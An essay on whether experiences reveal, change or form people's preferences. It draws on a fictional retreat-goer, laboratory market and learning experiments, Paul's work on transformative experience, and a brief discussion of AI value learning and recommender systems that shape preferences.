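# Can experience reveal preferences people cannot yet articulate?

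## Revealing a preference, forming one and changing one

People often say that an experience showed them what they had wanted all along. Suppose Ruth spends a week at a silent retreat because a friend asked her to come. She expects to dislike it, but she comes home wanting more time alone than she has ever had. She tells her friend that she must have been like this for years without noticing. She may be right, but it is also possible that the week changed her preference, or that she had no real preference about solitude until then.

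Researchers in several fields are interested in which of these happened. Economists study consumers who learn their tastes by trying things. Philosophers ask how anyone can sensibly choose to become a parent without knowing what it will be like, and psychologists record the new values that people report after a meditation course or a psychedelic drug. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers want machines that act on what people value. Here, a preference is a state of mind in which a person wants one option more than another, whether or not she ever gets to choose between them. Economists also use the term "revealed preference" for a preference that an observer infers from someone's choices, whereas Ruth says that she learned of her own preference through the retreat.

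Ruth is fictional, but bad forecasts like hers are common. Hatano, Ogulmus and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking about thinking*, asked 259 university students across six experiments to sit in a quiet room and do nothing. The students enjoyed it more than they had predicted. They also tended to choose checking the news online over sitting in the quiet room, although the two turned out to be about equally pleasant. A short sit seems unlikely to change anyone's tastes, so these students probably just learned something about themselves. A week of silence with teachers and a timetable is harder to interpret, because it might also change what a person likes.

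### Why people cannot say what they want

Before the retreat, Ruth could not have told anyone that she wanted solitude, perhaps because she had never experienced it. An adult with a job, a family and a phone can go for decades without a silent day. Economists have disagreed about how well imagination can substitute for experience. According to *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018), Tibor Scitovsky argued that people are bad at predicting what they will enjoy, and Gary Becker argued the opposite.

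Ruth may instead have lacked the words for her preference. She might have felt relief whenever guests went home and called it tiredness. Her preference would then have guided what she did (leaving parties early, offering to run the errand that nobody else wanted) while she sincerely denied having it. Someone in that position has already experienced short periods of solitude. She needs a description that fits, which a novel or a blunt friend might supply just as well as a retreat could.

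Ruth may also have had no preference to put into words. If asked about being alone, she might have answered one way on a crowded Monday and another way on an empty Sunday, with neither answer being more truly hers. An experience cannot reveal a preference to someone who does not yet have one, but it can still produce one.

### Tastes, and beliefs about tastes

A little notation keeps these possibilities apart. Write u(x; t) for how good an option x is for a person whose tastes are t. Here x is an evening alone, and t is whatever it is in Ruth that makes an evening alone good or bad for her. She cannot inspect t directly. She has beliefs about it, which give each possible t a probability p(t), and if someone asks how much she would like an evening alone, her best answer is an average over the possibilities:

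expected u = Σ p(t) × u(x; t)

An experience *reveals* a preference when t stays the same and Ruth's beliefs move towards it. *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)* (Chapman and Gneezy, 2024) gives the example of a person who dislikes the idea of raw fish, tries sushi and finds the first bite delicious. The paper interprets the bite as uncovering a liking the person already had. The economist Charles Plott's "discovered preference hypothesis" applies this idea to preferences in general.

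An experience *changes* a preference when t itself changes, say from t₀ to t₁, and the new tastes rank the options differently. Chapman and Gneezy's coffee drinker is an example. She is right when she first says she dislikes coffee, but she comes to like it because repeated exposure tends to increase liking, the bitterness bothers her less with time, and she learns to associate the taste with the lift from the caffeine.

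An experience *forms* a preference when the person had no single t beforehand. Several values of t would have fitted everything she felt and did, and the experience settles on one. Psychologists who write about "constructed" preferences, which people put together at the moment of choice or questioning, think many reported preferences are like this. Forming looks much like revealing, since both narrow a range of values to one. But when an experience reveals a preference, Ruth already had a single t, and the range was only in what she knew about herself. A badly run retreat might have left her ignorant or misled her, but it could not have made "I dislike solitude" true. If the retreat formed her preference, a worse week might have led her to dislike solitude, and she would have been just as right about herself.

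Real cases will often combine more than one of these. The retreat might have revealed a mild liking and then deepened it. Forming a preference can also be hard to distinguish from changing one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which reviews research on how preferences shift, reports that choosing alters people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. Other cases seem to depend on how one describes them. Chapman and Gneezy say that a frightened novice who comes to love skiing has gained the skill she needed to discover an existing preference, but one could as easily say that the lessons changed what she likes.

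Some economists would go further and deny that t ever changes. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that adapt to users' changing preferences, summarizes George Stigler and Gary Becker as arguing in 1977 that tastes are stable and that apparent changes in them come from accumulated experience with a good. Formally, they can always keep t fixed by adding Ruth's history to the description of x, so that "an evening alone after a week of practice" becomes a different option from "an evening alone". But she must then have fixed attitudes towards an enormous list of finely described options, most of which she has never thought about. This is also an awkward way to describe the effect of a drug that acts directly on the parts of the brain that tastes depend on.

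Ruth may also have learned a fact about solitude, for instance that she sleeps better after a day without talking. I set this case aside because it changes neither t nor her beliefs about t. *Preference Discovery* treats learning about the circumstances of a choice separately from learning one's own tastes. To tell a taste from a useful means, Chapman and Gneezy imagine a magic button that delivers the outcome without the activity. If Ruth would press it to get the good sleep without the solitude, then she wanted sleep all along and has found a new way to get it.

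### One pair of ratings, several histories

Suppose that Ruth rated an evening alone at 40 out of 100 before the retreat and at 70 after it. The retreat may have revealed a preference she already had. In that case, an evening alone was worth 70 to her throughout, but beforehand she thought it equally likely to be worth 70 or 10, so she rated it at 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40. Her rating rose to 70 because the week removed her doubt.

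The same numbers also fit a changed preference. In that case, solitude was worth 40 to Ruth before the retreat and 70 after it, and she knew its worth both times. The numbers also fit if her preference formed during the retreat. Her attitude was then unsettled between 10 and 80 beforehand, she wrote 40 because the form required a number, and by the end of the week she valued solitude at 70.

*HorizonBench* describes projection bias, the finding that people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they turn out to. Ruth's 40 could therefore have been an accurate report of her tastes in March and a poor guess about her tastes in April, so her wrong forecast does not show whether the experience revealed her tastes or changed them.

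The numbers may not measure the same thing. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe a patient who rates his chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After an attack of renal colic, he rates the same back pain at 3 because he has a new idea of what 10 is like. Ruth's scale could have changed in a similar way, or the meaning she gives "solitude" could have changed, perhaps from having nobody to talk to to quiet in company.

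Ratings also drift in people who don't go on a retreat. In *Psychological Effects of a 1-Month Meditation Retreat on Experienced Meditators*, the retreatants' average score for "non-attachment", roughly a readiness to let things go, rose from 122.6 to 136.3, while the comparison group's rose from 120.5 to 128.4. The difference between the two increases was statistically significant, but the comparison group's increase was more than half as large as the retreatants'.

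Data on many people over time are more informative. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, prove that sequences of choices can separate people who are learning about fixed tastes from people whose tastes evolve, while one-off choices cannot. This is partly because a rational learner's estimates should not drift in a direction she could have predicted. If a hundred people shared Ruth's doubts, and those doubts were well founded, about fifty should come home at 70 and fifty at 10, leaving the average at 40. If nearly everyone comes home at 70, something other than unbiased learning has happened, though it need not be a change of taste. Hatano and colleagues' students started with forecasts that were too low on average, and the estimates of such a group will rise as its members learn the truth. Frick and colleagues also assume in their main model that past choices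 do not affect present tastes, but the question about Ruth is whether a choice changed hers.

### Evidence that bears on the question

The ratings cannot show whether experience revealed a preference, formed one or changed one, so we need other evidence. Four kinds seem to me worth having, though each is open to another explanation.

If Ruth already liked solitude, other experiences should have revealed it too, such as a month in a cabin or a winter of living alone. Her preference should also stay the same whether a questionnaire says "solitude" or "being alone", and whether or not a teacher has just praised silence. Such agreement is evidence that Ruth didn't construct the preference on the spot. It is weaker evidence that the experience didn't change her preference, because mere exposure can affect people in a cabin just as it does in a meditation hall, and every experience might lead to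 70 by changing the person who has it. Researchers also can't compare two experiences by giving Ruth both, since the first would already have affected her when she started the second. They have to compare different people and assume that their tastes began alike.

Disagreement between routes doesn't settle the question either. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer with fixed tastes who learns them from how much she enjoys bundles of goods. If the same goods keep arriving together, she struggles to work out which of them she enjoyed. Her valuations can then shift and contradict one another, a pattern people associate with constructed preferences, even though her tastes haven't changed. A retreat is such a bundle, combining silence, early nights and no phone. Suppose an evening alone is worth 40 to Ruth and the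 extra sleep is worth another 30. If she attributes all 70 to being alone, she will overestimate how much she values it.

Waiting helps show whether Ruth's wish for solitude was part of a passing state. It probably was if the wish has gone by the summer, but not if it is still there a year later. Acquired tastes and habits also last, though, so a lasting wish doesn't show that the week revealed a preference she already had. Chapman and Gneezy point out that past behaviour can make an activity easier without making it more enjoyable, and Ruth has made solitude easier by moving her choir night, finding a quiet path by the canal and telling her friends not to ring on Thursdays. If the wish fades, she may still have the preference but have forgotten what the week taught her about it.

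Earlier behaviour is useful evidence because the retreat cannot have caused it. If Ruth was eating lunch alone five years ago, that is some evidence that the retreat revealed a preference she already had. But she may have disliked her colleagues, and anyone's past contains enough unusual behaviour to support more than one story. Her own memory is weak evidence, and a diary or an old calendar is better. Vanier and colleagues discuss the "then-test", in which people rate their earlier state again after the event, so that both ratings use the same inner standard. They warn that people partly reconstruct the past from their present state and from a theory about whether they have changed, so if Ruth believes she was always like this, she will tend to remember it that way.

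People's descriptions of an experience afterwards also do little to show whether it revealed a preference, formed one or changed one. *Factor analysis, emotional experience and behavioral feedback of contemporary Chinese youth*, a study of short monastic stays, quotes a participant who says that the stay "made me aware of many unnecessary material pursuits in my life". This sounds like a discovery, but the study lists the remark under changes in lifestyle and calls it a transformation.

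Finally, one can ask whether the earlier Ruth would have accepted the new preference as her own if she had known what the later Ruth knows. If so, the preference at least fits the standards she already had. If she would have been appalled, it looks more like the retreat replaced her old preference. Nobody can run this test cleanly. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some "transformative" experiences teach what a person could not have learned without them, so informing the earlier Ruth vividly enough might amount to sending her on the retreat. Her acceptance also wouldn't show that she already had the preference. Chapman and Gneezy mention people who dislike coffee and start drinking it to fit in with their friends. Such a person would welcome a taste for coffee in advance but would still have to acquire it.

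### Why a machine would need to know

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from their choices, words or reactions. The machine usually stores its estimate as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the person. (Economists, as *Preference Discovery* notes, use the phrase "value learning" for a person's learning of her own tastes.)

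How a machine should use Ruth's two readings, 40 and 70, depends on whether the retreat revealed, changed or formed her preference. If the retreat revealed it, the 40 was a poor reading of a preference that had stayed the same, and the machine should give it little weight. If the retreat changed it, both readings were accurate, their average of 55 never described her, and the machine needs a principle for choosing which preference to follow. If the retreat formed it, there was no correct figure to estimate beforehand, and a suggestion from the machine might itself have determined what she came to prefer.

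That last possibility arises in practice. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, observe that recommender systems learn what users like in order to make recommendations, which then change what users do and, as a side effect, what they prefer. They distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. If a system recommended the retreat to Ruth and then logged her 70 as a better estimate of what she had always wanted, it could not detect that it had helped to produce that number.

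## Learning one's tastes by trying things

Ruth's rating of an evening alone rose from 40 to 70 over one week. Economists see similar changes in laboratory markets, where people who trade the same thing over many rounds often end up valuing it differently. Under Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis (1996), the early valuations are partly mistaken. Plott proposed that people have stable preferences but have to discover them "through a process of reflection and practice" (quoted in Tufano, 2008, *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*). If he is right, an economist who wants to know what someone likes should pay most attention to the choices she makes after some practice and after seeing the results.

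The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued instead that valuations are unstable because people construct many preferences from whatever is at hand, such as the wording of a question or a number they have just seen. Someone may choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, then minutes later ask a higher price for the bet she turned down. At least one of those answers is an error under Plott's hypothesis, but if she constructed a different preference for each task, she had no underlying preference that either answer could misstate.

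Both views allow valuations to change with practice, so the change alone doesn't favour either. They differ on the effect of irrelevant cues. Suppose Ruth sees a meaningless number before she prices something, and it raises her price. Practice with feedback should gradually undo this effect if she has a preference to discover, but otherwise there is no underlying value for her price to return to.

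The disagreement would matter less if people could foresee what they would enjoy. *Preference Discovery* collects some of the evidence. Kahneman and Snell concluded in 1990 that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate. Loewenstein and Adler found in 1995 that people fail to predict changes in their own tastes, and a 2005 review by Wilson and Gilbert describes systematic errors in how people forecast their happiness. These findings are compatible. Ruth could probably predict how much she would enjoy Thursday's choir practice because she had been to so many, but a silent week was neither familiar nor immediate.

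Some of the evidence for Plott's view comes from experiments that vary feedback. A standard test uses the Allais paradox. Suppose someone can choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. Now suppose the choice is between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million. Many of the same people take the 10% chance. The second problem is the first with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from both options, and under standard theory, removing the same thing from both options should not change the choice.

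Van de Kuilen and Wakker had people make choices of this sort repeatedly in a 2006 experiment. *Preference Discovery* reports that repetition without feedback did not reduce the inconsistency, but people who received feedback became more consistent. Plott's hypothesis predicts this, since practice should only help people who can see the results. The result is weaker evidence that these people had found their true attitudes to risk. Someone who watches a few gambles play out might adopt a simple rule, such as taking whichever option pays more on average, and the rule would make her consistent whether or not it matched how she felt before.

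### Ten fruits and a loaf of bread

Nobody can easily check whether a person has discovered her real tastes, because nobody else knows what they are. *Preference Discovery* avoids this problem by assigning people their tastes. In February 2018, 646 people completed its experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In every round, each person had a budget to spend on bread and on whichever of ten invented fruits were available. Bread was always available and always gave 65 points a unit. Each fruit had a fixed value for that person, between 50 and 80 points, but she began with only a guess, which was the true value plus or minus a random error. Once she had bought a whole unit of a fruit, the software showed her its true value for the rest of the game. Subjects were paid for their points at the end, earning $4.80 on average.

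The experimenters varied the conditions. Some people played for 10 rounds and others for 20, with either three or six units to spend each round. The error in the guesses could be as large as 25 points for some people and 49 for others. Half of the fruits had a 25% chance of appearing in any round, and the rest had a 50% chance.

By the end of the 20-round game, the average subject had learned the value of about 87% of the goods by trying them. But only 50.2% of the people in that game had tried everything, and only 15.9% had in the 10-round game. The fruits people never tried tended to be rare, guessed to be worth little, or up against attractive alternatives. People with small budgets also tried fewer fruits. Much of this ignorance was harmless, because a fruit worth less than bread is not worth buying. But 42% of the people in the 20-round game missed at least one fruit that was worth more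 than bread.

Of the 299 people who played 20 rounds, 224 bought nothing new in the last five, so they had not simply run out of time. Their choices had settled down while many of them still didn't know about fruits they would have profited from. *Preference Discovery* argues that economists are mistaken when they take steady choices as a sign that people already know their tastes, because people who stop trying new things also choose steadily. Ruth had gone out with friends nearly every weekend for twenty years, but this doesn't necessarily show a firm preference for company, since she could have done so without ever finding out how she felt about spending a weekend alone.

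Inconsistent choices can also mislead an observer. In the earlier rounds, people often bought more of one fruit than another and later did the opposite, although the software had fixed every value before they started. Some of these contradictions were mistakes. In 21% of all choices, people bought something they had already tried when a better option they had also tried was available, though most of these mistakes lost them fewer than ten points a unit.

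People in this experiment lost little by not fully knowing their tastes. In the last round they earned 95.4% of what they could have earned with full knowledge in the long game, and 90.7% in the short game. But no fruit could be worth more than 80 points, so people who stuck to bread missed at most 15 points a unit. That cap was part of the design and doesn't limit how much a person might lose by never trying the right job or the right city.

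### Why untried things look worse than they are

The same experiment shows how people can become too pessimistic about things they have not tried. Suppose two fruits are each worth 70 points, and a player guesses 90 for the first and 50 for the second, so her guesses are right on average. She gets 65 points from bread, so she buys the first fruit and learns that it is worth 70. She doesn't buy the second and still thinks it is worth 50. Her guesses are now 10 points too low on average, because experience has corrected only the one that was too high.

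Across the whole group, the average error in people's guesses was close to zero in the first round. By the last round, guesses were on average 2.9 points too low in the short game and 2.0 points too low in the long one. These averages include the fruits people had already tried, for which the error was zero. In the long game, guesses for the fruits people still hadn't tried were 15.3 points too low on average.

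The size of this bias depends on whether people take first impressions at face value. *Preference Discovery* treats the guess on the screen as the player's belief. A player who knew that no fruit was worth less than 50 would not have believed a guess of 35, and would have suspected that most very low guesses were partly due to bad luck. Someone who corrects for this by the right amount doesn't become too pessimistic on average, however few things she tries. Outside the laboratory, people may correct for it somewhat, but they rarely know the range of possible values, and a bad first impression can be vivid.

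A filter of this kind may explain why novices sometimes like a thing more than they expected to. Most people who overrated it have usually tried it already, so many of the remaining people underrate it. The students who enjoyed sitting in a quiet room more than they had predicted could be an example. Volunteers should tend to err the other way, because people who pay for a retreat expecting to love it will include an unusual number who overrate it. The average volunteer might therefore come home a little disappointed. Ruth went because a friend asked her, so she belongs with the novices.

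### When a trial is worth its cost

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, show that a person may never learn some of her tastes, because trying a new thing means giving up something else. She is less likely to learn her taste for a good if she is impatient, dislikes risk, has little money or has little time left. The same is true if the good is rare, expensive or sold only in large quantities, or if her first impression of it is poor. Her choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what she would like best.

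The 2018 version of *Preference Discovery* illustrates its theory with Alice, a consumer who has fixed tastes that she doesn't know. She learns her taste for a good perfectly once she consumes enough of it, never forgets what she has learned, and plans ahead. These assumptions make learning as easy as possible. Her only obstacle is that she has to consume a minimum amount of a good, such as a bite of an apple, to learn her taste for it. Each trial therefore uses money that she could have spent on something she already likes. If a single atom of apple were enough, she could sample everything at almost no cost and would end up knowing all her tastes.

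In the experiment, a player might start with a guess of 50 points for a fruit, which could be off by up to 25 points either way. Suppose she thinks every true value from 25 to 75 is equally likely. She expects 50 points from trying one unit, 15 fewer than the 65 she would get from bread. There is a one-in-five chance that the fruit is worth more than bread, and in that case it is better by 5 points on average. Knowing the fruit's value is therefore worth 1/5 × 5 = 1 point for every unit she could buy later. With three units to spend each round, she gains 3 points on average each time the fruit appears again. These gains exceed the 15 points lost on the trial only if the fruit will appear more than five more times.

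In the first round of a 10-round game, a player can expect a rare fruit that has a 25% chance of appearing each round to come up 2.25 more times (9 × 0.25). In the first round of a 20-round game, a player can expect a common fruit that has a 50% chance to come up 9.5 more times (19 × 0.5). Only the player in the longer game should try the fruit, even though both players have the same guess about how much they will like it and may have the same true tastes.

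The result changes if the player knows that no fruit is worth less than 50. The fruit's true value must lie between 50 and 75, with an average of 62.5, so the player loses only 2.5 points on average by trying it. The chance that the fruit beats bread doubles to two in five, and the expected gain also doubles.

| | Rare fruit, 10-round game | Common fruit, 20-round game |
|---|---|---|
| Later appearances she can expect | 2.25 | 9.5 |
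| Expected gain if the value may be 25 to 75 (a trial costs 15) | 6.75 | 28.5 |
| Expected gain if the value must be 50 to 75 (a trial costs 2.5) | 13.5 | 57 |

Now even the person in the short game should try it. Including the other fruits, which this calculation leaves out, would reduce the gain somewhat. *Preference Discovery* also gives a formula for how high a person's guess about a fruit must be for the fruit to be worth trying, on assumptions that favour trying things. For a rare fruit at the start of the short game with three units a round, the formula gives about 45, so a fruit guessed at 50 would be worth trying. Whether it makes sense to try something therefore depends heavily on what a person believes about untried things in general, and a run of bad first impressions could leave her with beliefs that discourage her from trying more.

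The real players did not calculate so carefully. A person with 20 rounds to play has more to gain from early trials than a person with 10, but people in the 10-round game tried more of the available goods in the first round. The experimenters say they cannot explain this. After the first round, people in the 20-round game tried new things at a faster rate, as the theory predicts.

Outside the experiment, many of the most important choices come in large units. *Preference Discovery* mentions houses, jobs and life partners, and Ruth's silent week was another, though smaller than a marriage. Imagining an experience might teach people some of what having it would, which would make trials less necessary. Sometimes even a trial teaches little. For example, a person who gives to a distant charity may never find out whether the gift did what she hoped. How often a person gets to try something can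 also depend on someone else. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, whoever decides which goods arrive together can speed up or slow down a consumer's discovery of her tastes.

### Learning from a price, or drifting towards it

The fruit experiment's design assumes Plott's view that people have stable tastes to discover, because the software stored a true value for every fruit. The experiment can therefore show what follows from that view, but not whether it is true. To test the view, researchers need to see what people do with things that nobody has valued for them in advance.

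Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, ran auctions with 204 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student owned a lottery ticket, such as one with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50, and could sell it back to the experimenters. A ticket's value to a student depends on how she feels about risk, so she learns nothing relevant from other people's prices. If her valuation still moves towards those prices, the market is shaping it through an uninformative cue.

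Shaping can look just like learning from a mistake. In these auctions, each trader marked which prices on a list she would accept. Her asking price was the highest price she refused. The median asking price in the group became the market price. Traders who had asked for less sold their tickets, and the rest kept theirs. Sellers received the market price rather than their own asking price, so they could not gain by answering dishonestly.

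A trader whose ticket is worth £4 to her might ask for £6. If the market price is £5, she fails to sell and misses a gain of £1. Next time she may ask for less, but an observer who sees only her asking prices can't tell whether she is moving towards her true value or towards the market price. If the market price is £8, she sells anyway, so her mistake costs her nothing and gives her no reason to change her asking price. If she then asks for £7, the market price has probably influenced her. Isoni and colleagues call the correction of costly errors "market discipline", and they designed one set of auctions so that it would almost never operate.

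The experiment gave traders different tickets. Some held a poor ticket, with an 80% chance of £2 and a 20% chance of £9. Others held a good one, with a 20% chance of £7 and an 80% chance of £14. One trader in each group held a ticket that would pay either £7 or £9. Traders had to ask a price between the two prizes on their own ticket, and neither the poor tickets nor the good ones made up a majority, so the market price always fell between £7 and £9. The traders did not know what tickets the others held. A poor ticket paid £3.40 on average, so its holders repeatedly saw market prices more than twice that high. They nearly always sold, with 68% selling in every one of the first seven rounds, so asking for too much rarely lost them money.

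Their average asking price still rose, from £4.64 in the first round to £5.67 in the eighth. In control groups where everyone held the poor ticket, the average fell from £4.25 to £3.83. Holders of the good ticket saw prices that were low for what they owned, and their average asking price fell from about £11 to about £10, while the average in their control groups stayed near £11. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups had different tastes to begin with, so these differences are good evidence of shaping.

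Isoni and colleagues then moved these traders into new groups in which everyone held the same kind of ticket, so a trader who asked for too much could now miss a sale she would have wanted. Asking prices for the poor ticket fell a little before anyone had seen a new price, perhaps because the traders partly sensed that their figures had drifted. The market price then fell from £5.53 to £4.42 over eight rounds. It had ended at £3.68 in the control groups, so correction removed part of the effect and left about 74 pence of it. For the good ticket, the final prices were £10.33 in the new groups and £10.93 in the control groups. Both remaining gaps are statistically significant at the usual level, but only narrowly and only on one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The evidence that the effect lasted after correction is much weaker than the evidence that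 prices influenced people's valuations in the first place.

A separate auction, for the ticket that paid £1 or £50, gives stronger evidence of persistence. Before the first round, students guessed what the market price would be in the room's other group by picking a range from a list. One list ran from high to low, with £10 to £14.90 in the middle, and the other ran from low to high, with £3.10 to £4 in the middle. The ticket was the same whichever list a student saw, but the median asking price in the first round was £10.05 among students with the high list and £5.40 among those with the low one. Average market prices in that round were £10.19 and £6.90. After eight rounds of trading they had fallen to £6.33 and £4.38. The gap had shrunk from £3.29 to £1.95, but in this auction the remaining difference was clearly significant. Students saw their lists again just before the last round, which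 might have widened the gap, but prices also differed in the round before.

### A drink people had already tasted

Few people have strong feelings about a lottery ticket. Tufano looked for the same effect with a drink that every participant had tasted. He gave 200 students a 30 ml sample of half vinegar and half Lucozade, a sweet fizzy drink. They then bid in six rounds on how much money they would want for drinking another 60 ml. The auction used the same middle-price rule, in 32 separate markets of five or seven people. Winning bidders drank the mixture on the spot, so they had plenty of chances to learn how much they disliked it.

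If the students were discovering fixed dislikes, average bids should have stayed similar across markets, because Tufano had assigned people to them at random. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce. By the sixth round they accounted for 57%, as bids within each market converged and the market averages spread apart. A drop in errors might explain the convergence within markets, but not the growing differences between their averages. Each group seems to have drifted towards its own going rate for drinking vinegar.

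Tufano also estimated that people closed about 77% of the gap between their own bid and the last market price from one round to the next. That figure probably overstates the price's influence, because the price is near the middle of the group's bids, and someone who bids unusually high by accident will tend to bid lower next time whatever the price was. This problem doesn't affect the finding that differences between markets widened. However, Tufano mentions a study by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer that found no significant drift towards market prices.

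He also failed to create shaping on purpose. He first asked the students whether they would repeat the tasting for 5 pence, 25 pence or £1.25, hoping that the figure would influence their bids, but it had no significant effect. The students were apparently influenced more by prices set by the other people in the room than by an irrelevant number from an experimenter. However, the two differed in several ways, including that the students saw a new price after every round but the experimenter's figure only once.

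### What the prices changed

People can change their asking price for something without liking it any more or less. Isoni and colleagues discuss "bad deal aversion", a dislike of selling for less than the expected price. A trader who has watched tickets go for £8 may feel cheated at £5, even if she values the ticket no more than before. This would help to explain why high prices raised asking prices more than low prices lowered them, provided that people dislike a bad deal more than they enjoy a good one. A student might likewise refuse to drink vinegar for less than others were getting, even though it tasted exactly as nasty as before. If such reactions account for most of the effect, shaping is better evidence of how people feel about fairness and bargains than of whether their tastes are stable.

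The ticket auctions fit neither Plott's hypothesis nor the strongest form of the constructed-preference view. Correction pulled the shaped prices part of the way back, which should not have happened if people had no preferences before the experimenters asked. But prices still differed depending on the cues people had seen, whereas they should have met at the same point if people had exact preferences waiting to be discovered. Isoni and colleagues suggest that people have real but imprecise preferences. A trader may be sure that a ticket is worth between £3 and £5 to her but unable to give a more exact value.

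Suppose high prices have led this trader to ask for £6, and she misses a sale at £5.50. She knows she would have been glad of the money, so she lowers her price. Once she is asking for £4.80, no result will seem clearly wrong to her, and she can stay there indefinitely. Another trader with the same range, who has seen low prices, may settle just as comfortably at £3.20. Feedback has brought both traders back within limits they already had, but the prices they happened to see determined the exact figure each settled on.

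I think this is the most plausible reading of the auctions, though they don't prove it, and it could easily apply to Ruth. Perhaps no week of silence could have made her dislike an evening alone or want to live as a hermit. Between those limits her attitude may have been unsettled, and she may have ended up at 70 because she had good weather and a teacher she admired. If so, she would be only partly right when she says that she must have been like this for years, because the week would have settled her at 70 within a range that already existed.

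### Second thoughts at the checkout

Plott wrote of reflection as well as practice, and people may learn about their tastes by reflecting, without trying anything new. Klein, Walsh and Zhang (2025), in *Do I Really Want to Buy This?*, looked for evidence of this in seven months of records from about 1.67 million people shopping for mobile phones on a large online marketplace in Central Asia. In 59% of cases, a shopper who reached the checkout page didn't go straight on to pay. The page gave no new information about the phone, the price or the delivery, and paying usually took less than 30 seconds. Klein and colleagues think many shoppers reached the page, asked themselves whether the phone was worth the money, and decided it wasn't.

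Shoppers' later choices fit this account. On average, they brought cheaper phones to the checkout with each attempt, and no other feature of the phones showed a similar trend once the researchers had controlled for its correlation with price. Klein and colleagues built a model in which each shopper knows their true price sensitivity only roughly and learns more about it at each visit to the checkout. They estimate that shoppers underestimate their price sensitivity by 29.8% before the first visit and by 19% after two.

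The word "underestimate" is accurate only if shoppers get closer to the truth at the checkout, as the model assumes. Klein and colleagues also cite research on the "pain of paying", the discomfort people feel when they part with money. If that discomfort passes quickly, the checkout might only have made the price seem more important for half a minute, and it might have put some people off a phone they would have enjoyed for years. Data on how satisfied buyers were a year later would help to decide between these explanations, but a record of clicks doesn't include it.

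The advice one would give a shop depends on whether its checkout page reveals how much people care about money or changes it. Klein and colleagues estimate that if more than half of shoppers used a one-click purchase button, which leaves less time for second thoughts, the average buyer would be 5% to 9% worse off. To get that figure, they judge each purchase against the price sensitivity they treat as true in their model. If the checkout page changes that sensitivity, the button might harm shoppers less than estimated, and could even benefit some of them.

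## Choosing an experience that may change what one wants

Ruth took little risk by going on her retreat, since she could have gone home on the second day. People who have a child, emigrate or join the army can't back out so easily, and they may also end up wanting different things. The fruit experiment kept tastes fixed, so it left out this possibility. L. A. Paul argues that people usually make such choices by imagining what each future would be like and picking the one they prefer, and that choosing this way cannot be rational.

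### Paul's argument

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) begins with the standard account of rational choice. A person assigns a value and a probability to each possible outcome of each option, multiplies the two, adds up the results for each option and chooses the one with the highest total. Paul accepts rough figures, but someone who can't put even a rough value on an outcome can't do this calculation.

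Paul then asks where the values come from. Couples often used to have children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm, and they could judge those benefits without knowing how parenthood feels. Today people are more likely to ask whether they would enjoy being parents and find it meaningful. If they decide this way, the value of having a child depends largely on what it is like to have one.

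Paul argues that people cannot know this in advance. She calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without it. One example in her 2014 book, *Transformative Experience*, is the first taste of durian, a fruit that some people love and many others hate. Someone who has never eaten anything like it can read many descriptions and still not know how it tastes. She knows that she might find it delicious or disgusting, but as Paul points out in discussing Vegemite, an Australian spread, that isn't enough to assign a value to either outcome. She would also need to know how delicious or how disgusting, which she can learn only by tasting it.

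Rules for choosing without probabilities don't avoid the problem, because a person still has to know how good or bad the outcomes would be for her. Under the "maximin" rule, for example, a person takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who has eaten decent steak and bad fish before can use this rule to choose a plain steak over an unusual fish dish, but she can't apply it to durian if she has never tasted it, because she doesn't know how bad it can get.

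An experience is "personally transformative" if it changes what a person cares about, which eating durian rarely does. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire. All the vampires she has met love their new lives, including a friend who used to find the idea of drinking blood disgusting. The person choosing finds it disgusting too, but she probably won't once Dracula has bitten her. She would refuse if she went by her present tastes, but accept if she went by the tastes she would have afterwards.

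Paul thinks that having a first child is usually transformative in both ways. If she is right, nobody can rationally decide whether to have a child based on what they expect it to be like. She objects to people telling themselves afterwards that they knew all along how parenthood would suit them, but she doesn't say that either choice is wrong.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's solution is to choose based on whether one wants to discover what the experience is like, which she calls choosing for "revelation". A person who can't tell whether she will like durian may still know whether she wants to find out how it tastes. Someone who can't foresee life as a parent may also know whether she wants to discover it. *Choosing to be changed* quotes Paul on having a child: "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become".

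A person can choose an experience for revelation, in Paul's sense, without assuming that she has a hidden preference to uncover. Even if Ruth's retreat created her liking for solitude or replaced a liking for company, it was still a revelation, because she learned what a silent week is like and who she was at the end of it.

The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that a wish to make discoveries can't settle which discovery to make, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Suppose a woman can either have a child or spend the next ten years working abroad, and either would be new to her and would probably change her. She would discover something either way, so wanting to discover something gives her no reason to choose one over the other. If she is more curious about one life, something besides its novelty must be attracting her.

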